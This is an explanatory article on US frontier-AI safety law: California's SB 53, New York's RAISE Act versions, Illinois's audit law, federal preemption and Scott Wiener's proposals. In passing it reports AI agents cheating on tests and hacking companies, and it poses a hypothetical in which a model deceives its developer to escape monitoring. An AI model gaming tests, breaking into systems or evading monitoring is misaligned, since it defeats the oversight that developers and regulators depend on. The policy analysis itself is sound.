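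According to Broadband Breakfast, Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting, outside audits or openness about risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. SB 53's safety frameworks and incident reports fall within the restricted areas, but its whistleblower protections seem not to. The word "new" might let California keep the duties it already imposes but not add others, such as the audits Wiener gave up in 2025.

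House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

The negotiations changed after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. They take control in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. This is close to the opposite of the June draft, which would have suspended the strictest state laws on model development.

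If federal law sets only a floor, someone still has to decide whether the federal or state law is more protective. SB 53 might look weaker as a whole because, unlike the FRONTIER Act, it doesn't require independent audits. But if a court compared the laws one duty at a time, California could keep any requirement that was stricter than its federal counterpart, and companies would have to follow parts of both laws.

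As of early December 2026, Congress had not preempted state AI laws. The Democratic majority makes a ceiling on state AI safety rules less likely, but any bill will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the election will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

### Wiener's answers, from the courts to Congress

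Hours before Trump signed the order, Wiener and other California legislators sent a letter to the state's members of Congress. Its 20 signers asked them to resist preemption and offered to help write federal AI legislation. The signers wanted "a partnership that respects state authority", according to GovTech's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order*.

After the signing, Wiener was less diplomatic, calling it absurd for Trump to think he could "weaponize the DOJ and Commerce" against the states. He warned that if the administration tried to enforce the order, "we will see them in court". Legislators do not usually conduct such cases themselves, and California's attorney general would defend SB 53 or sue over lost grants. Jerry McNerney, another Democratic state senator, was calmer about the patchwork argument, saying "I've heard it before", but he also said he understood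 why differing state rules would burden companies.

In his February 2026 speech in Washington, Wiener called the funding threat and the attempts to revive the moratorium "shameful". He thought it absurd for Congress to do nothing about AI and also forbid states to act. He said SB 53 would make a "good national standard", but he did not want it to be the only one, because AI keeps changing and the law should not be "frozen in amber". Route Fifty also reported that he had no plans for another AI bill that year.

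Scott Wiener's campaign platform, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, goes well beyond SB 53. It calls for a federal AI safety regulator, minimum safety standards, independent checks and steep fines. Courts could halt development at a company that repeatedly and willfully broke the standards. Some of this resembles SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and let the attorney general seek court orders. The platform also promises to "defend states' right to govern when Washington won't".

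Wiener became more urgent after his election in November. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) summarizes his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, published on 9 November, in which he reacted to a new report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Many readers took the report as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes meaningfully to making better AI. Wiener called it "very concerning" and said, "We need to slow this down." He backed a strong federal regulator, testing, audits and a kill switch, but opposed broad preemption because states serve as laboratories for policy.

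On 3 December Wiener told an Axios event that Congress should take "very strong action" within its first 100 days. In *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, Lotz (2026) wrote that Wiener wanted to block recursive self-improvement until strong safeguards exist, "if ever". He also proposed limiting the computing power that companies use for research, development and training, with more of it going to consumer applications and safety research. He gave no figure for the limit.

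### Would Wiener trade preemption for a strong federal law?

Wiener's support for federal regulation is consistent with his opposition to preemption because he wants federal law to set minimum standards, and he has long treated state law as something to build on. In May 2026 he told Mission Local (2026) that "in an ideal world" there would be federal AI standards, and in 2024 he justified SB 1047 partly by Congress's failure to act.

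The argument that states are laboratories is harder to apply to Wiener's newer proposals. States can try different rules for chatbots or AI in hiring and compare the results, but they cannot easily test separate rules for a model that a company trains once and sells everywhere. A limit on computing power would be even harder to test, because if only California adopted one, companies could train their models in another state. If Congress set a national limit and let states adopt lower ones, a state with enough market power might set the limit for the whole country. Frazier and Thierer's complaint about one legislature deciding for everyone would then be much stronger than it is against SB 53's disclosure rules.

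Passing a federal AI law quickly may also be hard to reconcile with preserving state authority. Wiener says the country cannot take "a year or two to figure it out", but Trump and many Republicans want any such law to preempt state laws. Refusing preemption altogether could delay the safeguards Wiener considers urgent, but a law that includes it could leave the country with a weak federal regulator and no state able to do more.

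Wiener did not offer in any of these statements to give up state authority in return for a strong federal law, but he didn't rule it out either. In October 2025 he rejected a "watered-down ineffective law" that preempted the states, and a year later he opposed "broad" preemption. Neither phrase settles what he would do about a strict national law that displaced only state rules on the same narrow subject. He wouldn't have to make that choice under Trahan's floor, if it survives negotiations with Republicans. Wiener will have little seniority, and Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, questioned how much influence a freshman can have.

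### Election money on both sides

AI companies and their investors also fought over preemption through elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors one national framework, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target: Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for a US House seat in Manhattan. Some of its ads attacked his earlier job at the data company Palantir instead of his AI bill.

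Wiener's campaign benefited from more than $3 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic. When his opponents criticized this, Wiener answered that the group backed him for his record as the first American legislator to write and pass an AI regulation bill, Newsroom America reported.

His record makes that answer plausible, since he wrote SB 1047 well before the campaign. But the criticism is also fair, because Anthropic has a large financial stake in the laws he will help write. His demands since the election do not look like favors to the company, since a ban on recursive self-improvement and a limit on training compute would restrict Anthropic as much as its competitors. The METR report that alarmed him was also about Anthropic's progress.

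## How did Wiener's bills shape New York's RAISE Act and other state laws?

New York's RAISE Act drew on both of Wiener's bills. Alex Bores, who wrote it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn, started from SB 1047, and the version the legislature passed in June 2025 still resembled that bill. Governor Kathy Hochul then said she would sign only if the act used SB 53's text, and most of the amended act of March 2026 follows it.

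### Starting from SB 1047

Bores was working on a draft within months of Newsom's veto of SB 1047. "We focused a lot on what the feedback was for 1047," he told MIT Technology Review, in an article that Government Technology ran in early 2025 as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. He thought some of the criticism had been in good faith. He left out 1047's public computing cluster, its new state board and its shutdown requirement, which critics said would hurt open-source developers. Wiener was happy that his failed bill had inspired another, and advised New York's legislators to "buckle up and get ready".

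*A. 6453*, which Bores introduced in the New York State Assembly in March 2025, kept much of SB 1047's structure. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, and it required a "safety and security protocol", yearly outside audits, and incident reports within 72 hours. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Its maximum fines were set at half of SB 1047's percentages.

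The bill also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. This addition partly addressed Newsom's worry about smaller models.

The sponsors amended the bill twice in early June, and both chambers passed it on 12 June, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025). By then it had lost the audits and a section protecting whistleblowers. In *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley attributes these cuts to the 2026 amendments, but neither provision appears in the text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Bores's office explained that state labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

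The June 2025 version was still much tougher than SB 53 would be. It kept the release ban and required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation or $30 million for a later one. SB 1047 would have allowed the same penalties for a model that cost $100 million to train.

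SB 53 cannot have been the model for this version, because on 12 June it still contained only whistleblower protections and the computing cluster. Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor of the bill, reported on 9 July that Wiener had announced its transparency duties that day. Some of SB 53's ideas may have come from New York. Months earlier, Bores had defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the July draft of SB 53 used almost the same threshold. But Wiener credited California's working group for the July changes, and both offices could have taken the numbers from the same advisers.

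### Hochul's demand for California's text

New York's legislature can wait months before sending a bill to the governor, and the RAISE Act did not reach Hochul until 9 December. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, opponents including Andreessen Horowitz used the time to lobby, and one industry campaign group had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year.

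When Newsom signed SB 53 in September, Gounardes and Bores (2025) said California had shown that safeguards were "both necessary and possible", and that their own bill did the same "simple, crucial thing". This helped the case for passing a law but made it harder to explain why New York needed a different law from California's.

In December Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text that matched SB 53 almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the legislature refused. An anonymous source quoted in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* complained that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would "suddenly become the ceiling".

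Hochul's official reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point, since the June 2025 version did not define "appropriate safeguards" or "unreasonable risk". SB 53 is more specific about what a company must write down, but it leaves the harder problem of deciding how much risk is acceptable to each company.

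Hochul and the legislators seemed to reach a stalemate before the legislators won some changes, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and secured a new oversight office with broader powers than California's. Companies would also have to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, whereas Hochul's draft required them to describe only how they approach risks. But the sponsors lost the release ban and the test based on computing cost.

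Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, and Bores said the deal had "moved it beyond SB 53". Hochul signed the promised chapter amendment on 27 March 2026, as BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records. It repealed and replaced the entire article she had approved in December.

Gounardes blamed "tech and venture capital" for trying to write their own safety laws. The lobbying is well documented, and the final law gave its opponents much lower fines and no release ban. There is less evidence that lobbying caused Hochul's demand. She may also have wanted a law that another large state had already adopted because it would be easier to defend.

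### What changed between the versions

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models over 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus distilled models over $5 million; developers that have spent over $100 million on such models | Same as SB 53 |
| Outside audits | No | No | No |
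| Release ban | No | Yes, for unreasonable risk of critical harm | No |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

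None of the ten sections of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) protects employees who report serious risks, although the law firm Jones Walker wrote that the act bans retaliation against them. The omission matters less than it might, because most major developers are in California, where SB 53 applies. Employees in New York have to rely on the labor law that Bores cited.

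The amendments widened coverage in some ways and narrowed it in others. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $80 million on computing to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The amended act covers the model because it exceeds 10^26 operations, and the company's revenue makes it a large frontier developer. The June 2025 version would not have covered the model because the computing cost was below $100 million, unless the company had distilled it from a frontier model. As computing gets cheaper, that version would have missed increasingly powerful models.

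Now suppose a startup with $50 million in revenue spends $150 million training a similar model. The June 2025 version would have applied to it in full. Under the amended act, the startup must report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The attorney general can't fine it under the act's main penalty clause, because that clause applies only to large frontier developers. City & State noted that the revenue test also exempts some Chinese companies.

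Suppose that at noon on 1 March 2027, the company with $2 billion in revenue finds that its model has deceived it to escape monitoring, outside any test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The company would have to tell New York by noon on 4 March and California by 16 March. New York's deadline could be earlier if the company already had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred.

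If the company told neither state, it could owe each up to $1 million for a first violation, or $2 million in total, which is 0.1 percent of its annual revenue. A repeat violation could cost it up to $3 million in New York. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, if the model had cost enough to be covered.

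The sponsors kept their 72-hour reporting deadline, but it now applies to fewer incidents. Under the June 2025 version, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act, New York State Senate bill *S. 8828*, copies SB 53's rule that a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. New York would therefore learn of some incidents sooner than California, but might never hear about a theft that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

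### Did New York build on SB 53?

Wiener's office wrote in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (September 2026) that New York "built on SB 53" with the RAISE Act. This is a fair description of the amended act, which takes its definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk from California, along with the safety frameworks, the transparency reports and the clause accepting equivalent federal rules.

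New York also added provisions that SB 53 lacks. Every two years, large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and they must pay a share of the new office's costs. The office can write binding rules and consider requiring more reports, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law. This power could matter more than the higher fines, because New York can expand developers' reporting duties without new legislation.

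But Wiener's statement does not accurately describe the bill New York's legislature first passed, which came before SB 53's transparency requirements and drew more on SB 1047.

### Preparing for January 2027

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new office in the Department of Financial Services is called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state planned to start requiring developers to register in November.

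That left Gilman little more than three months to prepare before enforcement began. The department's experience with reports of cyberattacks on financial companies should help. But judging whether a company has followed its own AI safety framework takes different expertise, and the fees from developers will help only if the office can find people who have it.

The attorney general, Letitia James, will bring any lawsuits under the act. In September her office publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. The portal does not protect them from retaliation, a protection Bores had dropped from his bill. Hochul said the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI kill switch. Bores had left a similar requirement out of his draft to avoid repeating the fight over SB 1047.

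### Illinois brings back audits

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same basic definitions and thresholds as the California law and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law also bars cities and counties from making their own AI rules. It takes effect on the same day as New York's and has the same maximum fines.

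The Illinois measure's main addition is a mandatory yearly audit by an independent outside party, starting in 2028. Audit requirements had already failed in SB 1047, SB 53 and Bores's bill. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the Illinois sponsors got theirs through despite fierce lobbying by technology companies, though not by Anthropic or OpenAI.

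The auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. Still, audits address a problem with SB 53, which gives the state few ways to discover that a company has broken its own rules unless an employee reports it. Illinois also protects whistleblowers and requires confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

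Legislators elsewhere have proposed similar laws. Michigan already had a bill when Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* (2025) noted.

### A patchwork or a common standard?

Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws are consistent with one another. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote that Illinois had added to an "emerging patchwork". But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the laws as "essentially a national framework". In February, before Illinois acted, the Carnegie Endowment had similarly argued that the RAISE Act "harmonizes directly with existing rules".

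The evidence so far suggests that the state laws work as a common standard rather than a patchwork. The Future of Privacy Forum found "largely identical scope and core requirements" in California's law and the amended RAISE Act, and DLA Piper (2026) judged the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar apart from Illinois's audits. A company can write one safety framework for all three states and meet the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. New York's registration and Illinois's audits add costs, but neither stops a company from obeying the other states' laws. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have created much more of a patchwork, because New York could have blocked a model that California allowed.

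The approach also has some support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by John Bailey for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, concluded that mandated transparency was "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The White House disagreed, and after Hochul's September announcement an official there complained that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy".

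State requirements could still diverge. New York's office can add reporting duties on its own, and other states might require audits under standards that differ from Illinois's, which would create the duplication that Frazier and Thierer warned about in 2025. California and New York would already apply their shared clause on equivalent federal reporting rules slightly differently. A federal deadline of 15 days would match California's but probably be too long for New York.

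The Future of Privacy Forum also thought the RAISE Act might be more likely than SB 53 to survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, because it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. This limit may help in court, but it makes little practical difference because any model sold nationwide will operate partly in New York.

### The authors ask the companies to slow down

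By September 2026, the sponsors of all three laws wanted more than disclosure. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on AI companies to agree immediately on a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The companies would negotiate a pace of development, and outside parties would check that they kept to it until safety research had caught up. Wiener and the Illinois sponsors, Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also signed the statement.

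The lawmakers were reacting to reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies. According to Wiener's office, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The lawmakers' own laws, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, would not necessarily require a developer to report such a hack. If it injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

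The signers wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They said an agreement would not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. The signers had themselves written the country's main AI safety laws, none of which limits how fast a company may develop more powerful models.

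By mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The letter did not propose a limit on the pace of development, name anyone to verify compliance or set a penalty for a company that broke the agreement. It also did not address whether antitrust law would let competitors agree to slow down together.
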